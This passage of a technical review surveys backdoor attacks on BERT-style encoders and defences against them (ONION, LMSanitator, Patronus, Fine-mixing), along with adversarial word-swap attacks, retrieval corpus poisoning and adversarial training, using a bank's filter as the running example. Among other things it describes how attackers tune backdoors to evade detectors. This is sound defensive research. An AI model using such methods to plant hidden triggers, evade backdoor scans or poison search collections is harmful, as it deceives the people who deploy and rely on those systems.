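Suppose "The bank refused cf the loan." has a perplexity of 400, which falls to 90 without "cf" and rises to 450 without "bank". ONION would then give "cf" a score of 310 and "bank" a score of −50. It deletes every word that scores above a threshold, which the developer sets by trying it on normal messages. Ordinary words can also score above the threshold. In "Jagger the actor is someone you want to tq see again", the trigger "tq" scored 211 and "Jagger" scored 86, and ONION deleted both.

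Across three datasets and five attacks, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on normal text by about one point. Both drops depend heavily on the threshold. Against RIPPLES, the task-specific attack that also alters the trigger's starting vector, a tuned threshold lowered the success rate on film reviews from 100% to 62% and accuracy by 0.8 points. A threshold of zero lowered the success rate to 17% and accuracy by 3.3 points.

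Some triggers escape ONION because no single word stands out. Qi and colleagues concede that ONION is weak against triggers made of sentence structure, substituted words or whole sentences written to fit the context. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) gives the same explanation for ONION's poor results against sentence-structure triggers. The attack paper *UOR* (2023) suggests that ONION also struggles when a message contains several triggers, because deleting one leaves the perplexity high and so none of them gets a high score. Backdoors that work on any task often need several triggers inserted in a long text, which may hide them from ONION.

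ONION needs no access to the model, so a bank that rents its filter can use it. But it has to run GPT-2 again for every word in the message, and it may lower accuracy more than the original tests suggest. *Patronus* (December 2025) reports that ONION lowered accuracy on film reviews from 91.9% to 78.9%. In the original tests by Qi and colleagues, BERT never lost more than about four points on the same dataset, even with a threshold of zero. Neither paper explains the gap.

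### With the downstream model

A defender who has the model's weights can search for the trigger directly. For image classifiers, the usual method makes gradual adjustments to find the smallest change that pushes every picture towards one label. Text can't be changed gradually, since no token lies halfway between "loan" and "bank". PICCOLO (2022) instead gives each word in a list a probability of being the trigger and adjusts the probabilities. It then checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to the words it found.

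*LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes PICCOLO as the leading method for finding backdoors aimed at a known task. Wei and colleagues tested it on twelve encoders, each with six of the fixed-vector backdoors that Shen and colleagues designed to work on any task. PICCOLO's search settled on an answer for only five encoders, and those answers were words that happened to fool the classifier, not real triggers. Wei and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they had removed PICCOLO's final check, which is designed for backdoors in the head. But that check only filters the search's answers, so it couldn't have found the missing triggers.

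A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, consider someone who downloads a fine-tuned classifier from a stranger but can get the original BERT from its official source. They assume that the official weights are clean. If $\theta_0$ is the official encoder and $\theta_B$ the suspect one, the repaired model starts from

$$\theta_{\mathrm{mix}} = m \odot \theta_B + (1-m) \odot \theta_0$$

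where $m$ is a random list of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Each weight therefore comes from one model or the other. The defender then fine-tunes the mixture on a few clean examples, 64 in the main experiments.

Fine-tuning on so few examples probably leaves the trigger's starting vector unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore score each word by comparing how far its vector has moved from the official one with how common the word is. They then reset the 200 most suspicious vectors. In one model, the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1.

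The table gives their averages over seven attacks on BERT-base. Before any defence, every attack worked on all triggered texts.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after Fine-mixing | Attack success after plain fine-tuning | After pruning | After Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.7% → 89.5% | 100% | 100% | 16.6% |
| IMDB | 93.3% → 91.6% | 100% | 100% | 17.9% |
| Amazon | 95.5% → 93.6% | 100% | 99.7% | 12.0% |

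Fine-mixing lowers accuracy by about two points, and one attack on IMDB still worked 66% of the time afterwards. The method makes most sense for someone with very little labelled data, because fine-tuning the official BERT on the same 64 examples gave only 76% accuracy on SST-2. A bank with 10,000 labelled messages could instead discard the stranger's classifier and fine-tune the official checkpoint.

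*Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) drops the requirement for a clean copy. The defender averages the weights of the suspect model with those of several others from a model hub. The others may contain backdoors too, as long as they are different ones. Where $n$ models come from the same checkpoint and $\Delta_i$ is the change that fine-tuning made to model $i$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

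If one fine-tuner added a backdoor, merging $n$ models by averaging their weights shrinks it to $1/n$ of its size, which may be too little for it to work. But merging keeps all of $\theta_0$, so it doesn't remove a backdoor in the shared checkpoint. Fine-mixing doesn't either, since it would mix the backdoor back in.

In the distillation method Zhang and colleagues describe, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data, then trains the suspect model to match the copy's attention. This requires some clean examples but no clean model. However, the copy starts with the suspect model's weights, so if fine-tuning on a few examples leaves the backdoor intact, as it did in the table above, the copy may still have it.

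Pruning deletes the parts of the network that stay inactive on normal text, on the assumption that the backdoor uses separate parts. It usually lowers accuracy by less than a point, but it almost completely failed to remove backdoors in Zhang and colleagues' tests. *UOR* reports that the triggers still worked after resetting a layer or pruning, which mostly just changed the label each trigger produced.

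Backdoor Token Unlearning (2025) looks for tokens whose starting vectors moved suspiciously during training and replaces them with a neutral filler. This assumes the backdoor is in the table of these vectors, but Shen and colleagues' backdoor is in the layers. That probably explains why the defence only lowered the backdoor's success rate on film reviews from 99.6% to 83.0% in *Patronus*'s tests.

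### With the checkpoint before fine-tuning

A checkpoint has no labels because it has not been trained for a task yet, so a defender cannot search for words that force a particular label. But backdoors that work on any task usually give all triggered texts nearly the same output vector. Wei and colleagues designed LMSanitator to search for that vector without recovering the trigger.

LMSanitator inserts seven adjustable vectors, $p$, among the token vectors of an ordinary sentence $x$. They don't have to match any real word, so the search can change them gradually. If $h$ is the encoder's output, the search minimises

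$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(h(x \oplus p),\, h(x)\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{path}}$$

where $x \oplus p$ is the sentence with the insertion. The first term rewards insertions that move the output a long way. The second is low when different sentences end up with similar outputs, and the third steers the search away from vectors it has already found. In a clean encoder, it should be hard to find an insertion that both moves every sentence far away and brings them all together. The defender needs only about 2,000 clean sentences.

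Wei and colleagues ran LMSanitator on 960 BERT and RoBERTa models, half of them with backdoors, and classified 92.8% correctly. Accuracy ranged from 98% for BERT-base to 85% for RoBERTa-large. LMSanitator missed 40 backdoors and falsely flagged 29 clean models, or about 6% of them, which is a high rate for routine screening. If one encoder in a thousand had a backdoor, it would flag roughly 65 clean encoders for every backdoored one it caught.

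A longer search of 42 backdoored models found 239 of the 252 planted vectors. It also found all six vectors in one of the two models that the NeuBA team had uploaded to Hugging Face, and five of six in the other.

If the bank wants to use the encoder anyway, LMSanitator can monitor its output. It flags a message when more than 80% of the numbers in the output vector have the same sign as the corresponding numbers in a vector it found earlier. It then deletes words from the message, one or a few at a time, until the match disappears, and classifies what is left. This lowered the attack success rate below 5% in 50 of 72 experiments and below 1% in 40, with almost no loss of accuracy. These are best-case figures, because Wei and colleagues gave the monitor any planted vectors that the search had missed.

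The monitor is meant for developers who freeze the encoder and train a small number of extra parameters. If the bank fine-tunes all the weights, triggered outputs drift away from the vectors found in the checkpoint, and the monitor may stop recognising them.

An attacker can also train the backdoor to evade the search. Planting a single vector instead of six reduced detection to about 80% on RoBERTa-large but left it at 97% or more on the other three models. Scattering the outputs of triggered texts worked better. At one setting, LMSanitator found only 3% of the backdoored models, and the trigger still caused an error in 41% of news articles. However, normal accuracy fell by four points, and the attacker lost most control over which wrong label the model produced. Wei and colleagues call their method robust because of these drawbacks, but an attacker who would settle for any error might accept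 them.

### Patronus

*Patronus* again searches for the trigger itself, because fine-tuning changes an encoder's outputs but not the word that sets off the backdoor. It starts with eight random words and inserts each into ordinary sentences. It then adjusts the words so that sentences containing the same word produce similar outputs, which differ from the outputs for sentences containing another of the words or none.

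To choose a better word, Patronus estimates how much each alternative would lower the search's loss. If $e_w$ is the starting vector of word $w$ and $t$ is the current candidate, it favours the words with the lowest value of

$$(e_w - e_t)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_t}\mathcal{L}$$

Calculating the gradient $\nabla_{e_t}\mathcal{L}$ once is enough to estimate how each token in the vocabulary would change the loss, so the encoder doesn't have to run 30,000 times. Patronus then runs the encoder on the few best candidates and repeats the process. A second mode searches a list of 7,000 whole words, since a word such as "pulchritude" consists of several tokens.

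Patronus computes two cosine similarities for each candidate word. $S_1$ is the similarity between a sentence's outputs with and without the word, and $S_2$ is the similarity between the outputs for different sentences that contain it. Patronus reports the word as a trigger if $S_1$ is below 0.4 and $S_2$ is above 0.9. In one backdoored BERT, the planted token "dh" had an $S_1$ of −0.03 and an $S_2$ of 0.9998, while the harmless word "housemates" had an $S_1$ of 0.93 and an $S_2$ of 0.72.

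The experiments cover 15 models from eight families (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa, DistilBERT, ERNIE, BART and XLNet), but not ELECTRA or ModernBERT. The attacks are NeuBA and two versions of Shen and colleagues' method. Patronus recognised 435 of 436 backdoored models, missing only one DeBERTa. It raised no false alarms on 15 clean models, but with so small a sample, a method that wrongly flagged one clean encoder in ten would still have about a 20% chance of doing the same.

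Finding every trigger was harder. Patronus found 99% to 100% of single-token triggers and 77% to 86% of whole-word ones. It did better than LMSanitator in the same tests, but the researchers had rebuilt LMSanitator to search for words, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original. A defender also has to run both a token search and a word search, because each often misses the other kind of backdoor.

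After the search, the defender can block messages that contain the triggers or retrain the model. One option is to add the triggers to the labelled messages, keep the correct labels and fine-tune as usual. The other repairs the encoder beforehand by minimising

$$\sum_{x,k}\mathrm{MSE}\big(h(x \oplus t_k;\theta),\, h(x;\theta)\big) + \lambda \sum_{x}\mathrm{MSE}\big(h(x;\theta),\, h(x;\theta_0)\big)$$

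Here $t_k$ are the triggers found and $\theta_0$ is a frozen copy of the suspect checkpoint. The first sum trains the encoder to ignore the triggers, and the second preserves its behaviour on normal text. The repair needs no clean checkpoint, because the suspect one behaves normally without a trigger. Repairing BERT-base took three passes of about five and a half minutes each on one Nvidia H800.

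The table compares these repairs with older defences against one version of Shen and colleagues' attack on BERT. "Regularised pretraining" is RECIPE (2023), which continues pretraining on a little unrelated text while shrinking the weights, to weaken anything in the model that isn't needed for normal text.

| Defence | Accuracy, film reviews | Attack success, film reviews | Offensive language | News topics |
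|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.6% | 100% | 91.4% |
| ONION | 78.9% | 58.0% | 75.8% | 38.5% |
| Pruning | 91.2% | 59.9% | 98.7% | 72.6% |
| Token unlearning | 91.5% | 83.0% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Regularised pretraining | 90.9% | 18.2% | 54.5% | 13.9% |
| Patronus, during fine-tuning | 91.6% | 10.2% | 31.1% | 1.4% |
| Patronus, before fine-tuning | 91.7% | 9.0% | 45.6% | 3.5% |
| Clean BERT, for comparison | 92.7% | 8.0% | 30.9% | 5.6% |

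A clean BERT also gets some of these texts wrong, so the target is its error rate rather than zero. Patronus comes close to the clean figures except on offensive language, where the repair before fine-tuning leaves a gap of 15 points. It also worked on bge-large-en-v1.5, an embedding model, though the researchers tested that model as a classifier, not in a search engine.

They then gave the attacker three ways to hide from the search: keeping triggered outputs close to normal ones, scattering the outputs for each trigger, or making different triggers look alike. The first two mostly ruined the attack. The third left Shen and colleagues' backdoor working, but Patronus still found about 92% of the triggers overall. Repair lowered the attack's success rate on four tasks from 62–100% to 1–8%.

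These are good results against an attacker who uses only single-word triggers. The paper doesn't test the search on triggers based on style or sentence structure. It argues that rewriting a message in, say, the style of the Bible changes so much that simpler checks would catch it. That is plausible for the Bible, but less so for a grammatical pattern that customers sometimes use anyway. The paper also doesn't test backdoors that need two particular words together, like those in Linyang Li and colleagues' layerwise attack.

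### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that better searching can't solve the problem in general. Their two main constructions each rely on an assumption from cryptography or the theory of computation.

The first uses digital signatures for which only the attacker has the private key. The attacker adds a component to a classifier that reads part of the input as a message and part as its signature, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. The attacker can alter any input slightly to carry a valid signature. If nobody can forge the signatures, a tester who sends queries without the key has practically no chance of finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Someone who reads the model's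 internals, rather than only sending queries, might notice the extra component.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has every weight and all the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model, whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker draws that layer's numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling this distribution apart from the honest one would require solving a problem that researchers believe is intractable.

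Neither proof applies directly to BERT. Pretraining adjusts all of an encoder's weights, so no layer has a known random distribution in which to hide a pattern. The signature construction is more general, but the attacker would have to fit the check into a standard encoder's layers and make it work through a head that the bank trains later. The theorem leaves open whether this is possible. The backdoors in the experiments are far cruder. They pull unrelated sentences to almost the same point, and LMSanitator and Patronus depend on that.

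### One checkpoint and no clean reference

Suppose the bank has a BERT for financial text from an unknown publisher and nothing trustworthy to compare it with. The bank then can't use Fine-mixing, and merging would help only if it could find related models without the same backdoor. LMSanitator and Patronus still work, because they need only the checkpoint and some ordinary sentences.

If Patronus finds a word, the bank can check the result by adding the word to a hundred unrelated messages. If the messages' output vectors become nearly identical, the encoder has a serious defect. This doesn't prove that someone planted that word, because backdoored encoders often react to words their makers never chose. The researchers had planted only about half of the triggers that Patronus reported. But none of the candidates that the researchers list for a clean BERT came close to passing both tests,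 so one confirmed word is enough reason to reject the checkpoint.

If the search finds nothing, the bank has good evidence against backdoors in which a single word or token produces a fixed vector, provided its encoder belongs to one of the families tested. It has learned little about backdoors that are triggered by word combinations or sentence structure, or that target a particular task. Regularised pretraining is a reasonable precaution because it requires neither a known trigger nor a clean copy, and it lowered accuracy on film reviews by only about one point. But in the offensive-language test, the model still misclassified more than half of the triggered texts after this treatment, so the bank couldn't assume that its treated encoder was clean.

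Before doing any of this, the bank should fine-tune Google's original BERT on the same labelled messages and compare the two filters. If the financial version is only slightly more accurate, the bank can use the original instead.

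## Adversarial text and its transfer between models

A filter built on an honest checkpoint can still misclassify a message that someone has worded with care. The attacker here controls only the input. An adversarial example is a slightly altered text that keeps its meaning for a human reader but gets a different label from the model. If $F$ is the classifier and $x$ the original text, the attacker looks for a text $x'$ with

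$$F(x') \neq F(x), \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \epsilon$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures similarity of meaning and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. Nobody can measure meaning exactly, so every attack uses a rough substitute, and its reported success depends heavily on how rough that substitute is.

### TextFooler and BERT-Attack

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which needs only to send texts to a classifier and read the probabilities it returns. It first ranks the words by influence. For each word $i$, it deletes the word and records how far the probability of the current label $y$ falls:

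$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one in turn and measuring how much the probability of the original label falls. If the deletion changes the label, it adds the rise in the new label's probability. It then takes the most influential word and collects up to 50 near-synonyms from a table of word vectors. It drops those with a different part of speech and those that change the sentence's meaning too much, as judged by a separate sentence encoder. It tries the rest on the classifier. If none changes the label, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the original label's probability and moves on to the next word.

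Suppose the bank's filter gives "The bank refused the loan." a 0.95 probability of being a complaint. Removing "refused" lowers the probability to 0.55, and removing "loan" lowers it to 0.80, so TextFooler starts with "refused". Replacing it with "rejected" lowers the probability to 0.90, and replacing it with "declined" lowers it to 0.62, so TextFooler keeps "declined". It then replaces "loan" with "credit", which lowers the probability to 0.45, and the filter no longer treats the message as a complaint.

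Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead, BERT still classified 68.3% of short film reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to propose replacement words. It gives a plain BERT the whole sentence, with no words masked, and takes the most probable tokens at each position as candidates. Leaving the original word visible works better than masking it because BERT then favours words closer to it. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat.", "dog" would fit the gap just as well. Antonyms often fit too, so for sentiment tasks Li and colleagues remove them with a dictionary.

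The table gives their figures for both attacks on BERT-base, with 1,000 test texts for most tasks. The queries are averages per text.

| Task and average length | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | Queries | After BERT-Attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news, 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% | 4,403 | 15.5% | 1,558 |
| Film reviews, 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 1,134 | 11.4% | 454 |
| News topics, 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 357 | 10.6% | 213 |
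| MNLI, 11 words | 85.1% | 9.6% | 78 | 7.9% | 19 |

These results made the attacks famous but are now mainly of historical interest. The number of queries is a practical obstacle, since a bank could notice a customer who sends 454 versions of one message. Both attacks also need the filter's probabilities, which the bank could withhold by returning only labels. An attacker who prepares the text on a stolen copy of the filter avoids both problems.

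BERT-Attack also lowered the accuracy of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, from 89.8% to 10.2% on film reviews. An attacker can therefore use a public checkpoint to find plausible words even when the target model doesn't use that checkpoint.

### Stricter checks on meaning and grammar

In one review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative, and a human reader's judgment might well have done the same. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give this as an example of an attack that counts as a success only because its check that the meaning is preserved is too loose.

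Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes had preserved the meaning of a text. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, below their threshold of 4. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. Judges who saw a mixture of real and altered film reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

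Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings, with an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1 on film reviews. Part of the difference may come from the question raters were asked. Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even when the meaning has changed. But a change in meaning doesn't always change the correct label, and when Jin and colleagues also had people label the reviews, the labels of the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time.

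Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler's search with stricter rules. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words to 0.9 and between sentences to 0.98, levels they had chosen by asking people, and rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4, and the attack success rate against BERT collapsed:

| Task | TextFooler | With stricter rules |
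|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Image captions, whether one follows from another (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Removing the rule on word similarity raised the attack's success rate back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar rule raised it by less than two percentage points. Most of TextFooler's original success therefore came from loose synonyms, and BERT is much less fragile than the first papers suggested.

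BERT-Attack has a milder version of the same problem. In Li and colleagues' own test, people labelled 91% of original film reviews correctly and 85% of altered ones. On MNLI, their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, so the alterations probably changed the correct label for some pairs.

The remaining 5% to 15% still matters to the bank, because an attacker can try several messages and needs only one to work. In one of the surviving examples, changing "film" to "films" was enough to switch the model's label for a review from negative to positive. The strict rules also apply only to attackers who care about grammar, and a customer who wants a message misfiled may not. Morris and colleagues accept that looser rules are appropriate in some situations, and they tested only synonyms, not full paraphrases. Encoders also serve as safety filters for chatbots and websites, and attackers can evade those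 too.

### Robustness by family

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, a test set that lets researchers compare encoder families on the same adversarial texts. They applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks. Some methods swap words or introduce typos, while others rearrange sentences or add distractions such as a meaningless web link. The set also includes difficult examples that people wrote for earlier tests.

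Wang and colleagues ran the word-swapping attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models. They kept an example made against one of these targets only if it also fooled the other two, and dropped word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. Five people then labelled each remaining example, which stayed in the set if at least four of them chose its original label.

Automatic filters and human annotators together removed about 90% of the examples, and TextFooler's success rate on sentiment fell from 95.4% to 9.0%. The paper's abstract attributes all of these removals to changed meanings and confused annotators, but its breakdown shows that the automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples, for failing to fool the other models or changing too many words. Of the examples that people saw, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and 20% to 30% because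 the label had changed. These results support Morris and colleagues' objection, but less strongly than the 90% figure suggests.

The final test set has 4,978 examples. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of each model (xxlarge for ALBERT) on ordinary GLUE data and averaged the scores over the five tasks:

| Model | Ordinary GLUE | AdvGLUE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |
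| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness among these models. ELECTRA has the highest clean score but the second-lowest adversarial score. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.68 across all five models, but about −0.34 without BERT, which is worst on both. Four or five models are too few to establish a correlation in either direction, but they are enough to show that a bank can't pick the most robust encoder from clean scores.

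ELECTRA's weakness also varies by task. It matches RoBERTa on sentiment, at about 59%. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and where guessing would give about 50%, it scores 23.0%, compared with 45.4% for RoBERTa and 79.0% for DeBERTa. Replaced-token detection could be responsible, but the experiment doesn't test this, and the families also differ in training text and size.

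The ranking is biased because every word-swapping example had to fool BERT and RoBERTa to get into the set. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the BERT and RoBERTa in the table with new random seeds, but these are still closely related to the models used to select the examples. ALBERT and DeBERTa may be ahead partly because they weren't used in the selection. ELECTRA wasn't used either and still did worse than RoBERTa, so the bias can't explain the whole ranking.

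These scores date from 2021 and do not cover ModernBERT, NeoBERT or the other encoders of the past two years. Results on clean text, such as the French comparison in which the DeBERTaV3 design beat ModernBERT, are not a safe guide to robustness. A bank choosing between those two would have to attack both fine-tuned models itself, with the same limits on how much an attack may change the text's meaning.

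### Transfer between downstream models

An attacker who can't query the bank's filter hundreds of times can prepare a text on another model and hope that it transfers. Guo and colleagues claim that a shared checkpoint strengthens transfer, and they cite *BERT-ATTACK* and *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020). Neither paper isolates the effect of sharing a checkpoint.

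Yuan and colleagues trained 63 classifiers, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and many older networks, on short film reviews and news topics. They attacked each with synonym swaps and tested 500 successful examples on the other models. They then changed one feature of the attacker's model at a time and compared transfer with its level between two identically designed models. On news topics, with one of their two attacks, changing the tokenization scheme (whole words, pieces of words or single characters) reduced transfer by 28.6 percentage points. Changing the architecture reduced it by 19.7 points, the starting word vectors by 8.5 and the number of layers by 6.6. Tokenization had the largest effect with both attacks and on both datasets.

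The next table shows the share of examples that fooled the tested model, again on news topics. "Encoders" covers BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT together. A CNN is an older network that processes short runs of words.

| Source of the examples | Tested on encoders | Tested on LSTMs | Tested on CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 39.6% | 35.7% | 34.8% |
| LSTMs | 19.0% | 44.8% | 35.3% |
| CNNs | 16.9% | 34.3% | 44.2% |

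Adversarial examples made on an encoder fool encoders about twice as often as examples made on older networks do. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT have different checkpoints and vocabularies, so this difference can't simply be attributed to a shared checkpoint. The average doesn't separate the effect of their similar design from the effect that sharing a checkpoint would have.

Li and colleagues' transfer test comes a little closer because it uses BERT-base and BERT-large, separate checkpoints that Google trained on the same text with the same vocabulary. The table shows how many examples the tested model still classified correctly, so a lower figure means more transfer. The older network is an LSTM for film reviews and ESIM for MNLI.

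| Tested model | Source of the examples | Film reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Older network | 83% | 60% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 71% | 45% |
| BERT-large | Older network | 87% | 59% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 86% | 43% |

On MNLI, adversarial examples from the other BERT were clearly more effective. On film reviews, they were more effective in one direction and made almost no difference in the other. A close relationship between two models sometimes seems to help the attacker, but these pairs differ in architecture as well as ancestry.

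Adversarial text can also transfer between models that share no checkpoint. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes phrases that lower a classifier's accuracy on many texts. Phrases prepared on an LSTM lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier by 14% to 51%.

Shared labelled data is one likely reason that adversarial text transfers between models. Yuan and colleagues combined six models and extracted general replacement rules, such as changing "brilliant" to "brainy" in a positive review. "Brainy" was not associated with positive reviews in the training data, and any model trained on that data could learn the same accidental pattern, whatever its checkpoint. The rules fooled encoders in 58.3% of film-review classifications and 33.0% of news-topic classifications, with up to 30% of the words changed and no queries to the victim model.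 Models that two banks trained on separate collections of complaints would share fewer of these accidental patterns, so these experiments probably overstate how well attacks would transfer between them.

A clean test would need three models, $A$, $A'$ and $B$, with the same architecture and the same kind of fine-tuning data. $A$ and $A'$ start from one checkpoint and $B$ from another. If $T(A \to B)$ is the share of examples made on $A$ that also fool $B$, the effect of the shared checkpoint is

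$$T(A \to A') - T(A \to B)$$

The 25 MultiBERTs checkpoints, which differ only in their random seeds, would be well suited to testing whether attacks transfer better between models that share a checkpoint. Models that shared one of them agreed somewhat more often than models that didn't, which hints at a modest effect on transfer. But none of the experiments above compared transfer in the two cases, so there is little direct evidence for Guo and colleagues' claim.

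There is somewhat better evidence that knowing the victim's starting point helps an attacker who can also query it. Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, attacked fake-news classifiers that started from GloVe, a public table with one fixed vector per word. The attacker queries the classifier on 1,000 words, then uses the public vectors to predict how it will treat the other 42,000 or so. The predictions were right for 89.3% of the vocabulary when the victim had kept the GloVe vectors frozen, 62.4% when it had fine-tuned them, and 52.5% when it had started from random values instead. GloVe is much simpler than BERT, so the figures don't carry over, but they are consistent with the argument that frozen components help an outside attacker most.

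Pal and Tople also attacked a fake-news classifier based on BERT. Shortening real articles was enough to make it label 78% of them fake. The classifier had learned to use length as evidence of whether an article was fake, and an attacker could have found this out without knowing which checkpoint it used.

### Passages written to rank highly in search

Developers of search systems often use an embedding model unchanged. An attacker can then prepare a text on the same encoder the victim uses, so the attack doesn't need to transfer between models.

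In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), Zhong and colleagues add a few passages to a collection so that the search engine returns them for many unrelated questions. The engine has an encoder $E_q$ for questions and an encoder $E_p$ for passages, and ranks passages by the dot product of the two vectors. For a set $Q$ of sample questions, the average score of a planted passage $a$ is

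$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q)^{\top} E_p(a) = \bar{q}^{\top} E_p(a), \qquad \bar{q} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q)$$

So the attacker needs a passage whose vector has a large dot product with the average question vector, $\bar{q}$. If the questions cover many subjects, one average represents them badly. Zhong and colleagues therefore sort the questions into clusters and write a passage for each cluster.

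Search encoders trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages seemed harder to attack than others. Zhong and colleagues' attack still succeeded against them more than half the time with up to 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection. The same passages also had a high success rate when the researchers added them to other kinds of collections, such as financial documents and online forums, and asked new questions.

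That result covers new questions and new documents, but it doesn't show whether a passage prepared for one encoder works on another. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) also notes that the method assumes access to a complete training set of questions. Someone attacking the bank's internal search would have to guess what its staff ask, although the results on unfamiliar collections suggest that a rough guess may be enough.

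The attacker also has to get text into the collection. This is easy if the search engine indexes public web pages or customer messages, and much harder if it covers only the bank's own manuals. The score does not reward readable text, so checking new documents for improbable wording, as ONION does for backdoor triggers, would be a sensible first defence. An attacker who knew about the check could accept a lower score in exchange for more natural wording.

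### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is to attack the filter, add the successful examples to the training data with their correct labels, and train again. The results are inconsistent:

| Study | Attack and task | Accuracy under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | TextFooler, short film reviews | 11.5% → 18.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | TextFooler, SNLI | 4.0% → 8.3% |
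| Li and colleagues | BERT-Attack, MNLI | 7.9% → 23.1% |
| Morris and colleagues | TextFooler and the stricter version, short film reviews | No significant change |

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues had also found no gain, using an earlier attack on other models. Morris and colleagues averaged over five random seeds, which makes their negative result more convincing than one from a single run. Even in the best result in the table, the model is wrong on three-quarters of the attacked texts.

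Training on adversarial examples can reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly. Li and colleagues' model lost half a point on MNLI. But Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on normal reviews, while training on the smaller set from the stricter attack raised it slightly. This makes sense if TextFooler changed the meaning of many examples, because the model would then be learning from wrong labels.

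Generating the examples also takes time. In 2020, BERT-Attack took 16 seconds to attack a long film review, so 10,000 texts of that length would have taken about 44 hours. The retrained model also has new weaknesses, which require new examples.

SMART and FreeLB slightly perturb the token vectors during training instead of searching for adversarial words. On AdvGLUE, SMART raised RoBERTa's average from 50.2 to 53.7 and also improved its ordinary score. RoBERTa gained 25 points on RTE but lost nearly eight on sentiment. FreeLB left RoBERTa's average almost unchanged, and SMART lowered BERT's from 33.7 to 30.3. Switching from RoBERTa to DeBERTa, with no special training, gained more than any of these methods.

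### Certified defences

Adversarial training protects, at best, against the attacks that the developer tried. A certified defence instead proves that no attack of a particular kind can succeed on a given message. Let $S(x)$ contain every text that an attacker could make from $x$ with an agreed list of substitutions, and let $s_k$ be the model's score for label $k$. The message is safe if the right label $y$ wins in the worst case:

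$$\min_{x' \in S(x)} \Big[\, s_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} s_k(x') \Big] > 0$$

Testing every text in $S(x)$ is impossible. A message of 20 words with five possible substitutes for each has $6^{20}$ versions, about 3.7 quadrillion. Interval bound propagation, which Morris and colleagues mention as a way to guarantee robustness to small edits, instead computes the range in which each number in a word's vector could lie, then the range of every number in the next layer, and so on to the scores. If the lowest possible score for "complaint" is above the highest possible score for "other", no combination of substitutions can change the answer.

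However, the ranges widen at every layer, and in an encoder with twelve layers of attention they can easily become too wide to prove anything. Developers can use a smaller model or train it to keep the ranges narrow, but both tend to lower accuracy. Randomised smoothing works with a large encoder as it is. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a message and takes the majority label, from which it derives a statistical guarantee. This requires many runs of the encoder for every message and loses some accuracy because the model classifies damaged text.

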